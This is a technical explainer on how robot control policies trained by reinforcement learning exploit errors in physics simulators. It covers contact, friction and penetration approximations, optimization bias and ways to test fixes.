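# Hardening physics simulators against exploitation in robotics reinforcement learning

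## How robots are trained in simulation and what counts as an exploit

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. In robotics the controller is called a policy. It is usually a neural network that takes in sensor readings, such as joint angles and speeds, and outputs an action, such as a target angle for each joint. Engineers write a formula that scores the result of each action, and this score is the reward. A walking robot might gain reward for moving at the commanded speed and lose some for straining its motors or knocking its knees. An episode is one run, from a starting pose until the robot falls or time runs out. The training algorithm collects experience from many episodes, adjusts the network to make actions followed by high reward more likely, and repeats the process. It aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with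 later rewards discounted.

Training on a real robot is slow and damages the hardware. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate that learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On a real robot, that would take months of continuous operation, wear out parts, and require a person to reset the machine after each fall. Researchers therefore usually train the policy in a simulator and copy the finished version to the robot. The core of the simulator is a physics engine, the software that computes how simulated bodies move and collide.

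A simulator can also run many robots at once. Older set-ups computed the physics on ordinary processors and trained the network on a graphics processor (GPU), and copying data between the two slowed training. NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, released in 2021, kept the physics and the learning on the same GPU. According to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), this change cut the time to train one policy on many tasks from days or weeks on thousands of processor cores to hours on a single GPU.

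Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early demonstration with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They simulated 4,096 copies of it in parallel. Each copy took 24 actions between network updates, and the full 1,500 updates took under twenty minutes. At 50 actions per simulated second, the copies together accumulated about 34 days of robot time. The team then ran the policy on a real ANYmal, which walked up and down stairs.

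### One cycle of the simulation

Rudin and colleagues used a fairly typical set-up, in which the policy issues a command every 0.02 seconds of simulated time. The engine advances the world in increments of 0.005 seconds, called time steps, so it calculates the physics four times for every command.

The cycle begins with the policy's inputs, which are the velocity and rotation of the trunk, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, the previous action, and 108 measurements of the height of the ground nearby. The simulator provides exact values, but a real robot has to estimate them from imperfect sensors, so Rudin and colleagues added random noise to the inputs, scaled to measurements from the hardware. The policy then outputs a target angle for each joint.

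A motor model then converts the target into a torque. The simplest common version is a proportional-derivative controller:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{*} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q^{*}$ is the target angle, $q$ the current angle and $\dot q$ the joint's speed, while $k_p$ and $k_d$ are constants that set how stiffly the joint pulls toward the target and how strongly it resists motion. Simulators often assume that the joint receives exactly this torque at once, although a real motor has delays and limits. Simulating the electrical behavior of every motor in thousands of robots would add computation at every time step. ANYmal's motors drive the joints through springs, which makes them hard to model by hand, so the researchers used a small neural network to predict their torque. They wanted as few physics calculations per command as possible but could not use fewer than four, because longer time steps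 made the motor network unstable before they made the physics unstable.

The engine then runs collision detection, looking for bodies that touch or overlap. Overlap between bodies that should be solid is called penetration. Detecting collisions and calculating contact forces take up much of the computing time, so engineers simplify the shapes. Rudin and colleagues let only the robot's feet, shanks, knees and trunk collide with anything, so its other parts could pass through obstacles. They also built the terrain from a coarse grid and corrected the vertical faces of the steps afterwards.

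MuJoCo Warp, a GPU version of the widely used engine MuJoCo, also limits the number of contacts, because it reserves a fixed amount of memory for them before the simulation starts. If the robots produce more contacts than the memory holds, the result is "undefined behavior", according to MuJoCo's documentation. The engine can print a warning when this happens, but printing slows the simulation badly when many robots exceed the limit at once, so users can switch the warnings off. The documentation advises them to check a stored error flag from time to time instead.

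Once the engine knows which bodies touch, the contact solver computes the forces between them. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of the engine's documentation that covers its mathematics, gives the equation of motion as

$$M\dot v + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

where $M$ is the inertia of the robot as felt at its joints, $\dot v$ the joint accelerations, $c$ the effect of gravity and of the robot's own rotation, $\tau$ the torques from the motors and other applied forces, and $f$ the contact forces, which the matrix $J^{T}$ translates into torques at the joints. With $f$ in hand, the accelerations follow by simple algebra. Finding $f$ is the hard part. The forces have to stop bodies from sinking into one another, they may push but not pull, and friction may not exceed a certain fraction of the push. For perfectly rigid bodies this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every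 case quickly. MuJoCo replaces it with an easier problem in which contacts are slightly soft. Other engines approximate in other ways.

The solver then improves its answer in repeated passes until the answer settles or the number of passes reaches a limit. Lowering the limit can save time, but the MuJoCo Warp documentation warns that lowering it too far can make the simulation inaccurate or unstable.

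The integrator finishes the physics by turning accelerations into new velocities and positions. The textbook version, with $h$ for the time step, is

$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_t$$

This rule holds the acceleration $a_t$ constant for the whole step, which is inaccurate when a foot strikes the ground. Engines mostly use somewhat better rules, but all of them work in finite steps, and halving the step roughly doubles the computation.

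After the fourth physics step, the simulator calculates the reward from the new state. Rudin and colleagues added up nine terms. The largest rewards were for following the commanded velocity, and the other terms included penalties for torque, jerky motion and collisions. The robot starts over when its trunk touches the ground or after 20 seconds, whichever comes first. All nine terms are calculated from the simulator's own numbers, so speed added by an engine error earns as much reward as speed produced by the legs.

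Engineers accept so many shortcuts, even with fast computers, because training benefits from extra speed. When running one robot in real time, even an inefficient solver can keep up with most robots. In optimization, however, "there is no such thing as fast-enough simulation", according to the MuJoCo documentation, because any time saved can be used to generate more training data and so produce a better policy. In the ANYmal experiments, the physics took longer than any other part of each cycle, including the reward calculation and the neural networks.

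### The engines in use in 2026

MuJoCo is a free, open-source engine from Google DeepMind, known for its soft contacts and common in research. MuJoCo Warp, which NVIDIA and Google DeepMind maintain together, runs the same kind of physics on NVIDIA GPUs. Each step takes longer than in the original, but MuJoCo Warp completes far more steps per second when simulating thousands of robots at the same time.

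PhysX is NVIDIA's open-source physics engine. Most people in robot learning use it through Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a framework that adds motor models, simulated sensors and training tools to PhysX and copies one scene into thousands that run in parallel.

NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research founded Newton, a newer framework, as a Linux Foundation project, and version 1.0 came out in 2026. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* describes it as a shared framework that can run several solvers, including MuJoCo Warp and Disney's Kamino, and can replace PhysX as the physics engine under Isaac Lab. Knowing which framework a policy trained in is therefore not enough to identify the physics it trained on. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, Newton's MuJoCo solver also uses MuJoCo's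 collision detection by default, though users can switch to Newton's own.

Genesis, an open-source engine released in late 2024, has a Python interface and runs on GPUs. It combines rigid-body physics with solvers for liquids, cloth and other soft materials. Drake, from the Toyota Research Institute, has a "hydroelastic" contact model that spreads pressure over a patch of surface, whereas most engines use a handful of points. Newton now includes a contact model inspired by Drake's.

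### Reality gap, simulator exploit or bad reward

None of these engines reproduces the world exactly. Any difference between simulated and real behavior is part of the reality gap, whether or not the policy benefits from it. For example, the real stair-climbing ANYmal took its height measurements from a far from perfect map that it built from laser scans. This made the policy less reliable, mostly at high speed, so the team capped the commanded speed at 0.6 meters per second. But the policy had learned the skill its designers wanted, and its reward in simulation had not depended on a mistake in the physics.

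A simulator exploit is behavior that earns reward because of an error in the simulated physics and would not earn it on the real robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that policies can perform very well in simulation purely by taking advantage of modeling errors and corner cases. An exploit requires a reality gap, but a simulator can have such a gap without any policy gaining from it.

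People often group simulator exploits with a different problem, rewards that specify the wrong goal. The best-known case comes from *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), in which the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks. He used artificial evolution, in which the computer tests a population of several hundred creatures, then copies and mutates the best. The mechanics differ from those of reinforcement learning, but both methods search for whatever scores well. Sims's search could change the creatures' bodies as well as their control systems.

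For walking, the score was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped the creatures would develop legs or perhaps a snake-like crawl. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that at first he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A tall body stores energy by standing upright, and falling turns that energy into speed. Some of the creatures also somersaulted to travel further. Sims fixed this by running the simulation with the muscles switched off until each body had collapsed and settled, and only then starting to score.

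Sims's creature fell over because his score rewarded falling. This did not require a fault in the physics, since gravity also accelerates a real tower as it falls, and a wooden copy of the creature would topple in much the same way on a laboratory floor. A better physics engine would therefore not have helped Sims.

A later experiment supports this reading. Peter Krčah used different simulation software to breed creatures that could jump, and scored them by the highest point their center of gravity reached. Some of the winners were static towers that never left the ground. He then changed the score to the height reached by the block that started lowest. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air, earning nearly ten times the previous score. A bug usually affects only one program, so finding much the same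 trick in two suggests that the fault lay in the scoring.

Sims also found simulator exploits, including swimmers that twitched small body parts to gain speed from integrator errors. On a screen, a twitching swimmer and a toppling tower may look equally absurd, so strange behavior is a poor guide to whether the simulator or the reward is at fault. Rudin and colleagues saw simulated ANYmal robots drag a leg or carry the trunk unreasonably high or low. A real robot can do these things too, and the team eliminated them by adjusting the reward weights. A more useful check is whether the behavior would still earn its reward under perfect physics. If it wouldn't, it is an exploit, and if it would but is still unwanted, the reward is at fault.

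Aljalbout and colleagues offer a way to put numbers on part of this. They define the performance gap of a policy $\pi$ as

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,\right|$$

where $J$ is the return that the policy earns on average in each setting. An exploit makes the gap large, because part of the simulated return depends on physics that the real world lacks. So can an ordinary modeling error, which means that a large gap does not prove an exploit. A toppling tower would leave the gap close to zero, since it scores well in both places, and a team that only compares simulated with real scores would miss it.

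The survey has a separate measure for errors in the simulated motion itself:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\Big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

For a robot in state $s$ that takes action $a$, $T$ gives the probabilities of what happens next, and $D$ measures how far the simulator's probabilities are from the real ones. The average covers situations that occur in the real environment, so it is useful for judging everyday accuracy but can miss exploits. An exploit may depend on a posture or a pattern of motor commands that never occurs on the real robot, and errors there don't count toward the average. A simulator can therefore closely match every recorded walk of a robot and still contain a large error that training has not yet reached.

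## Why optimization finds a simulator's errors

Training keeps changes to a policy that raise its simulated score, so over many updates the policy tends to exploit simulator errors that raise its score and avoid those that lower it. This happens even when the errors favor no policy on average. Researchers call the resulting overestimate simulation optimization bias. It is the amount by which a policy's simulated return exceeds its true return because the policy was selected on an imperfect simulator.

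### The bias as an inequality

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the bias an exact form. They start from the fact that nobody knows a robot's physical parameters precisely. They write $\xi$ for one full set of parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, and treat it as a random draw from a probability distribution. Each $\xi$ defines one version of the simulator. A policy is a list of numbers $\theta$ (the weights of its network), and $\Theta$ is the set of all policies that training could produce. $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the return that policy $\theta$ earns on average in version $\xi$. The quantity that matters is the average over all versions:

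$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

In this theory, $J(\theta)$ is the policy's true return. Nobody can run infinitely many versions, so training uses an estimate from $n$ of them:

$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta,\xi_i)$$

For a policy chosen in advance, this estimate is too high as often as it is too low, in the sense that its average over all possible draws equals $J(\theta)$. But training doesn't choose the policy in advance. It looks for the policy with the highest estimate, and this creates the bias $b$:

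$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

The left-hand term is the average, over all possible sets of $n$ simulators, of the best score on each set. In the right-hand term, each policy's scores are averaged before the best policy is chosen, so the term is the highest true return that any policy can reach.

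The proof takes two steps. Let $\theta^\star$ be the policy with the highest true return. For any set of simulators, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for $\theta^\star$, since $\theta^\star$ is one of the candidates. This holds for every set, so it also holds on average, and the average estimate for $\theta^\star$ is simply its true return:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\hat J_n(\theta^\star)\big] = J(\theta^\star)$$

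Muratore and colleagues derive the same result from Jensen's inequality. They describe the bias as always positive, although it is zero when $\theta^\star$ ranks first in every draw.

The policy that training actually selects, $\theta_n^\star$, can disappoint by more than $b$, because it may be worse than $\theta^\star$. Its average overstatement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\hat J_n(\theta_n^\star) - J(\theta_n^\star)\big] = b + \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta^\star) - J(\theta_n^\star)\big]$$

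The last term is the return lost by picking the wrong policy, which Muratore and colleagues call the optimality gap.

They illustrate the theory with a person in a catapult who has landed at random on either Mars or Venus, wants to be thrown as low as possible, and can control only how far the spring is stretched. Tuning the spring on a sample of landings fits it to the proportion of Mars landings in that sample, which usually differs a little from the true one. With 30 sampled landings, the resulting bias was about 0.9 meters of height. The bias shrinks as the sample grows, because a lucky error in one version of the simulator is averaged with results from all the others. Their training algorithm, SPOTA, relies on this and adds more versions until its estimate of the optimality gap is small enough.

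Randomizing a simulator's parameters assumes that the real robot is one of the versions the distribution can produce, and Muratore and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee this. Every draw of mass and friction still runs on the same contact solver, so if the solver is wrong, every draw contains the same error. Averaging over the draws doesn't reduce that error, however many parameters the team randomizes.

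### One hundred equal gaits

Suppose a team simulates 100 gaits and keeps the one with the highest score. Every gait would earn a return of 10 on the real robot, but each simulated score is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score will average about 12.5, which overstates the chosen gait's real return by about 2.5.

Suppose 100 gaits would each score 10 on the robot, and the simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to each score. The optimizer selects the gait with the largest positive error. On average that error is about 2.5, so the selected gait appears to score about 12.5 but scores only 10 on the robot. Running the simulation again doesn't reveal the problem, because the simulator produces the same error every time.

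If the team tries 10,000 gaits, the winner appears to score about 13.9 and still delivers 10. The simulator is as accurate as before, but the larger search has turned up a larger error in the winner's favor. The largest of $n$ normal errors grows slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ minus a correction that matters at these sizes and is given in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes* (Ma and Tian, 2025). Even a million gaits would raise the apparent score only to about 14.9. Improving accuracy has a stronger effect, since halving the errors halves the overstatement. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the team would have to try roughly two million gaits before the winner appeared to score 12.5 again.

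So far the errors have only made the team overestimate the chosen gait's reward, because every gait was equally good. Now suppose that one gait would really earn 12 and the rest 10, with errors as before. Among 100 gaits, the best one gets the highest simulated score about a third of the time. Among 10,000, it does so only about 4% of the time, because many more mediocre gaits could get a large error in their favor. With the same simulator errors, searching more gaits therefore makes the team more likely to choose one that walks worse.

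*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and pick the highest. In its simplest case (quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*), three options are all worth zero. If the estimates have errors of standard deviation 1, the option that looks best appears to be worth 0.85 on average. This overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option can then rank first on its true value rather than through error. According to a 2007 correction to the paper, the average overestimate falls to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart.

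The gait example is therefore a worst case in one respect, because nearly all its gaits are equally good. It also assumes that the errors are independent, normal and equally large for every gait. In practice, two similar gaits usually share an error, so 10,000 variations on a trot provide far fewer chances of a large error than 10,000 independent draws. But the error from a bug that throws the robot across the room doesn't follow a normal distribution, and it can add far more to the return than a few standard deviations. Reinforcement learning also doesn't pick from a fixed list of gaits. Once a slight twitch earns a little extra reward, the next update makes a bigger twitch more likely, so training can move step by step toward an error that random sampling would almost never find.

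### An audit of a learned simulator

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) documents the problem in the Robotic World Model, a published system for the ANYmal D walking robot. The system replaces the physics engine with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and joint commands. The network then uses its own prediction as input to predict the state after that. Researchers call these predicted runs "imagination", and a policy can train in them as it would in an ordinary simulator.

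The system's developers had released one trained network and one 200-second recording of simulated trotting. Singh rebuilt the learned simulator from this recording, trained policies in three rebuilt versions, and tested them in a hand-made MuJoCo model of the robot, with no hardware tests. The developers' walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the MuJoCo model, so a good policy could walk there.

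The three policies trained in the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 MuJoCo episodes, although at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes (about one) had ended in a fall. Their imagined returns were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in the developers' released network had an imagined return of only 2.07 but fell in 10% of its MuJoCo episodes. Ranking the four policies by imagined return would have put the best one last.

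Singh traced the failure to the recording, whose 10,000 rows contain no falls. The part of the simulator that predicts the end of an episode therefore had no example to learn from. Even when Singh supplied the true motion leading up to a fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The policies' simulated states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released network. That far from the data, the simulators kept the robot upright when it would have fallen under real physics, and the policies received the reward.

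One common remedy is to train several predictors and subtract their disagreement from the reward, so that a policy gets less reward where the predictions are uncertain. When Singh rebuilt the simulator with five predictors trained on the same data, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode.

More accurate prediction didn't reliably help either. Singh trained 18 copies of the released network a little further on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 then predicted the MuJoCo robot's motion better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk, including the three with the lowest error at each distance.

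Singh also trained simulators from scratch on 6 million MuJoCo transitions (steps from one state to the next). One of them predicted more accurately than the released network over 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh ran the developers' walking policy inside it, the policy fell in 39% of imagined episodes, compared with none inside the released network. This comparison is weaker evidence, because Singh later found two mistakes in how these simulators were trained.

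Accuracy may still matter despite the audit's results. In an earlier test of the released network and eight compressed copies, the three simulators with the lowest errors were also the three that produced walking policies. It is unclear whether 100-step accuracy ranks simulators by how well their policies walk, because a test found a correlation of 0.16 with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65. The best rankings came from running the developers' policy inside each simulator and measuring either how closely it still followed its commands or how much the network's five built-in predictors disagreed. The two measurements worked about equally well, but both require a policy that already works, and Singh warns that they may only measure how far each copy had moved from the original network.

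Robots do fall in MuJoCo and PhysX, where gravity is part of the equations, so this particular failure belongs to learned simulators. The mismatch behind it is more general, because a simulator that is accurate on average can still be wrong exactly where a policy goes. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, would therefore judge a simulator by its worst case:

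$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big|$$

Here $V_\pi(M)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in the real world $M$, $V_\pi(\hat M)$ is its return in the simulator $\hat M$, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies under consideration. By this standard, some errors do not matter. For example, a simulator that leaves out the static on a television in the room predicts the scene badly but gives every policy the correct return.

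Nobody can measure this worst case directly, because that would require running every policy on a real robot. Dann and colleagues approximate it with a second learned function, but most robotics teams have to judge a simulator from a few policies.

### Three ways to judge a fix

When a team changes the simulator to remove an exploit, that exploit may stop working, but training may find another. A fair test of the change therefore requires retraining the policy in the changed simulator before measuring anything.

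The most direct way to measure exploitation is to compare simulated and real results. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested nine navigation models on a small wheeled robot in a real room and in a simulation made from a scan of that room. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, and some models had learned to use this to cut corners through space that the real robot could not cross. Across the nine models, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Changing a few simulator settings raised it to 0.844, but when the models were ranked by a measure that included both success and path length, 5 of the 36 pairs were still in the opposite order on the real robot.

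A high correlation between simulated and real returns can hide an exploit that helps every policy equally. If an engine error adds 5 to every otherwise accurate simulated return, the correlation is still perfect, so teams also need to check the size of the gap. The correlation also depends heavily on the choice of tasks and policies. *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates on general manipulation tasks and 0.74 across all tasks. The policy it tested had learned from real demonstrations and no simulated data, so it had no opportunity to exploit the simulator. A high correlation for such a policy is weak evidence that reinforcement learning wouldn't find exploits in the same simulator.

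*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that the usual correlation is unstable when policies have similar real success rates, and recommends measures based on rank. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, treat a low correlation as a sign that the policy has exploited the simulator, but ordinary modeling errors can also lower it by changing how the policies rank. Every comparison of this kind also requires trials on the real robot.

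A team without a robot to spare can count only the successes from physically plausible episodes. *IndustReal* (2023) did this for assembly tasks by excluding episodes in which parts overlapped too deeply. This catches a policy that succeeds by pushing a peg through the side of a hole, but it misses errors that produce no overlap, such as a simulated motor that responds instantly. Motion can also be consistent and still wrong. Singh tried to detect bad predictions by checking whether the joint angles changed as the joint speeds implied, but a score based on this check did no better than chance. Reporting the share of excluded episodes helps, since a policy that succeeds in 95% of plausible episodes may have exploited simulator errors in half of all its attempts.

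The remaining option is to run the policy in an engine not used in training. Singh did this for 80 episodes in MuJoCo and exposed the failure without any hardware. An exploit that depends on one engine's contact solver should stop earning reward in an engine that computes contact differently. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues report notable differences between engines even for rigid bodies, and name numerical solvers, friction and contact models among the usual causes.

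Testing a policy in a second physics engine can miss errors that both engines share. Engineers often copy the same motor model and robot dimensions into both, so a mistake in the model or the dimensions goes unnoticed. A sound policy can also fail the test because the second engine is wrong. A failure shows that the policy depends on something the engines simulate differently, but finding out which engine is closer to the real robot takes further work.

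Repeated use weakens all three measurements. If a team trains 50 policies and keeps the one that scores best in the second engine, it has also selected for that engine's errors, and the winning score is inflated for the same reason as the luckiest gait's. Real trials are noisy, so the best of 50 hardware results will tend to overstate how good the policy is. The remedy is to measure the chosen policy again in trials that did not influence the choice.

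## Exploits of penetration, friction and collision handling

Walking, grasping and assembly all depend on contact, which every physics engine approximates. Each approximation fails to enforce some condition that real contact obeys, and a policy can exploit this whenever it makes the task easier.

### The conditions that real contact obeys

Take a robot's foot near the floor. Let $\varphi$ be the gap between them, $f_N$ the floor's push on the foot and $f_T$ the friction force along the floor. The bans on overlap and on pulling fit into one line, together with the fact that the floor cannot push a foot that it isn't touching:

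$$0 \le \varphi \;\perp\; f_N \ge 0$$

This relation is the Signorini condition, where $\perp$ means that at least one of the two quantities is zero. Once the bodies touch, engines usually apply the condition to their separation speed $u_N$ instead of the gap.

Coulomb's law sets the limit on friction, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient:

$$\|f_T\| \le \mu f_N$$

Plotted in three dimensions, the permitted forces form a cone, which is wider for surfaces with better grip. If the foot slides with velocity $u_T$, friction reaches its limit and points straight against the motion:

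$$f_T = -\mu f_N \frac{u_T}{\|u_T\|}$$

This last rule follows from the maximum dissipation principle, which holds that friction removes as much energy from a sliding contact as it can.

*Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) explains why engines rarely solve these conditions exactly. A contact may stick, slide or lift off, and different equations apply in each case. The velocities determine which case applies, but they depend on the contact forces, which the engine has yet to compute. With rigid bodies, many sets of contact forces can also be correct. For example, a four-legged robot standing still can press its feet inward or outward against the floor by different amounts without moving.

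### Springs that let bodies overlap

The simplest approximation, penalty contact, treats the surface as a spring with a damper. If two bodies overlap by a depth $d > 0$, the push is

$$f_N = \max(0,\; k\,d + b\,\dot d)$$

where $k$ is the stiffness, $b$ the damping and $\dot d$ the speed at which the overlap grows. This gives up the ban on overlap, since a resting body gets no support until it has sunk in. With a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per meter, a foot that presses with 200 newtons sinks one centimeter, and harder pressing takes it deeper.

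A foot sinks only slightly into a thick floor, but a body can pass through a thin wall. Collision code usually finds the shortest movement that would separate two overlapping shapes, and the engine pushes in that direction. Once the center of a fingertip has passed the middle of the wall, the shortest way out is on the far side, so the contact force pushes the finger through. A policy rewarded for reaching something behind the wall would therefore benefit from pressing hard. Stiffer contact springs reduce the overlap but need shorter time steps to remain stable.

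A fast body can also cross a wall without overlapping it at any time step. Most engines check for collisions only once per step. A fingertip 1 centimeter across, moving at 8 meters per second, travels 4 centimeters in a 0.005-second step, so it can be in front of a 2-centimeter-thick panel at one check and behind it at the next. The engine detects no contact and applies no force, so a better contact formula would make no difference.

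Search algorithms find gaps in simulated physics. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots that sank into the ground between time steps and drifted along on the upward pushes that followed. They also report that a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms placed every atom at the same point. The physicists running the search changed their model to forbid this, but the next search found low-energy results that broke a different physical law.

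Some simple models treat friction as a damper too, with a force proportional to sliding speed up to the Coulomb limit:

$$f_T = -b_T\,u_T$$

A stationary object now gets no friction, so it creeps under even the lightest sideways load. If $b_T$ is 1,000 newton-seconds per meter, a steady push of 10 newtons moves a heavy cabinet at 1 centimeter per second, or 20 centimeters in a 20-second episode, while a real cabinet would stay put. A policy rewarded for moving the cabinet could exploit this by pushing lightly for the whole episode. In a gripper, the same error makes a held object slip slowly downward. This hurts a policy that has to hold the object but helps one that has to lower it gently.

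### Rigid solvers and their shortcuts

Complementarity solvers keep the Signorini condition and look for forces that satisfy it at all contacts together. To make the problem easier, many of them replace the round friction cone with a four-sided pyramid:

$$0 \le u_N \perp f_N \ge 0, \qquad |f_x| \le \mu f_N, \qquad |f_y| \le \mu f_N$$

Here $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the two components of friction along the surface. The problem becomes linear, but the friction limit depends on direction. At the corners of the pyramid, both components reach their limits together, so total friction can be $\sqrt{2}$ times the Coulomb limit, about 41% too high. A policy could lift an object that a real gripper would drop by turning the gripper until the load runs diagonally.

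The pyramid also bends the paths of sliding objects, because the solver favors friction forces at the pyramid's corners. When Le Lidec and colleagues shoved a simulated cube straight across a plane, it veered to one side. A policy that pushes objects toward a target could use this to steer them. Adding sides would bring the pyramid closer to a cone but require more computation.

Even rigid solvers allow some overlap, because they advance in finite steps. A common remedy, the Baumgarte correction, requires overlapping bodies to separate at a speed proportional to their depth:

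$$u_N \ge \beta\,\frac{d}{h}$$

Here $h$ is the time step and $\beta$ is the fraction of the overlap to remove in one step. If $\beta$ is 1 and the step is 0.005 seconds, an overlap of one centimeter produces a speed of 2 meters per second, enough to throw a body 20 centimeters into the air.

The engine can also correct a penetration in the wrong direction. A foot that has sunk into a flat floor has an obvious way out, but where two corners or edges meet, several ways out may be almost equally short, and a tiny movement can switch the engine from one to another. Collision code often treats corners as special cases, and ordinary testing can easily miss mistakes there.

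When Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for jumping, they exploited an error in the collision code. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures launched themselves into the air by knocking corners of two of their own body parts together in a particular way. In real physics, two parts of one body push on each other with equal and opposite force, so knocking them together cannot lift the creature off the ground. After Sims fixed the bug, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

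He could also have switched off collisions between a creature's own parts, as many robotics teams do to save time. That removes this exploit, but it lets legs swing through each other and so permits gaits no real robot can perform.

In NERO, a video game in which players train robot soldiers by artificial evolution, players could put up walls to teach the robots to find their way around obstacles. During the game's development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that carried them up the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. After NERO's developers closed the loophole, the robots walked around the walls.

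Finally, a solver may stop before it has finished. Le Lidec and colleagues list Bullet, PhysX, ODE and DART as engines that have used projected Gauss-Seidel by default. This method corrects one contact at a time and repeats the cycle because each correction disturbs the others. It reaches moderate accuracy quickly but can stall when contacts affect one another strongly. In one test, the researchers stacked a 1,000-kilogram cube on a one-gram cube. The methods that work contact by contact reached their iteration limit and produced unrealistic motion, while three methods that treat all contacts together handled the stack successfully. Few robots encounter such an extreme mass ratio, but a policy can move toward it by squeezing a light part between heavy ones.

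The same methods can leave spurious forces in a body that isn't moving, as if its feet were stretching it. These forces cancel, so they don't change the motion, but a simulated force sensor would register them. A policy that reads contact forces could therefore learn to rely on a signal that a real sensor never gives.

### MuJoCo's soft convex contacts

MuJoCo turns contact into a convex optimization problem, which has no false minimum to trap the solver. In the notation of Le Lidec and colleagues, slightly adapted, the problem is

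$$\min_{\lambda \in K}\; \tfrac12\,\lambda^{T}(G+R)\,\lambda + \lambda^{T}(g-u^{*})$$

The unknown $\lambda$ contains the contact impulses, each a force multiplied by the time step. $K$ is the set of impulses that the friction cones allow, and $G$ describes how an impulse at one contact changes the velocities at all of them. $g$ contains the velocities the contacts would have without contact forces, and $u^{*}$ is the target velocity, including any correction for overlap. $R$ makes the contacts soft. MuJoCo solves an equivalent problem in terms of the joint velocities.

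The softness gives up strict non-penetration and strict sticking. For a contact that is neither sliding nor lifting off, the solution is

$$u = u^{*} - R\lambda$$

so the contact yields in proportion to the force on it. Bodies sink slightly into each other under load. Because $R$ also acts sideways, a contact that should stick can creep as it does with damper friction, although usually more slowly. Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo sets $R$ to a small fraction of the diagonal of $G$, which makes the problem easier to solve but doesn't describe any material. Drake uses a similar formulation with a more physical choice of $R$. When the researchers added sideways softness under a standing Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, its feet oscillated where dry friction should have held them still.

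The convex form also weakens the Signorini condition at sliding contacts. For a contact that keeps pushing while it slides, and leaving out softness and overlap correction, the solution has

$$u_N = \mu\,\|u_T\|$$

Under the true law, two surfaces that are pushing on each other do not separate ($u_N = 0$). Here they move apart while still pushing, across a gap of up to $h\mu\|u_T\|$. With a time step of 0.005 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.5, a foot skidding at 2 meters per second would hover 5 millimeters above the floor, which could be enough to clear a small ledge that would catch a real foot. The gap shrinks with shorter time steps and slower sliding. Researchers disagree about whether it matters in robotics.

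RaiSim, an engine designed for robots, uses a contact model that restores the Signorini condition during sliding but gives up the maximum dissipation principle. As a result, friction no longer points exactly against the motion and removes too little energy. Objects slide faster than they should, which would favor a policy rewarded for sliding an object as far as possible.

### Ramps, boxes and a false grasp

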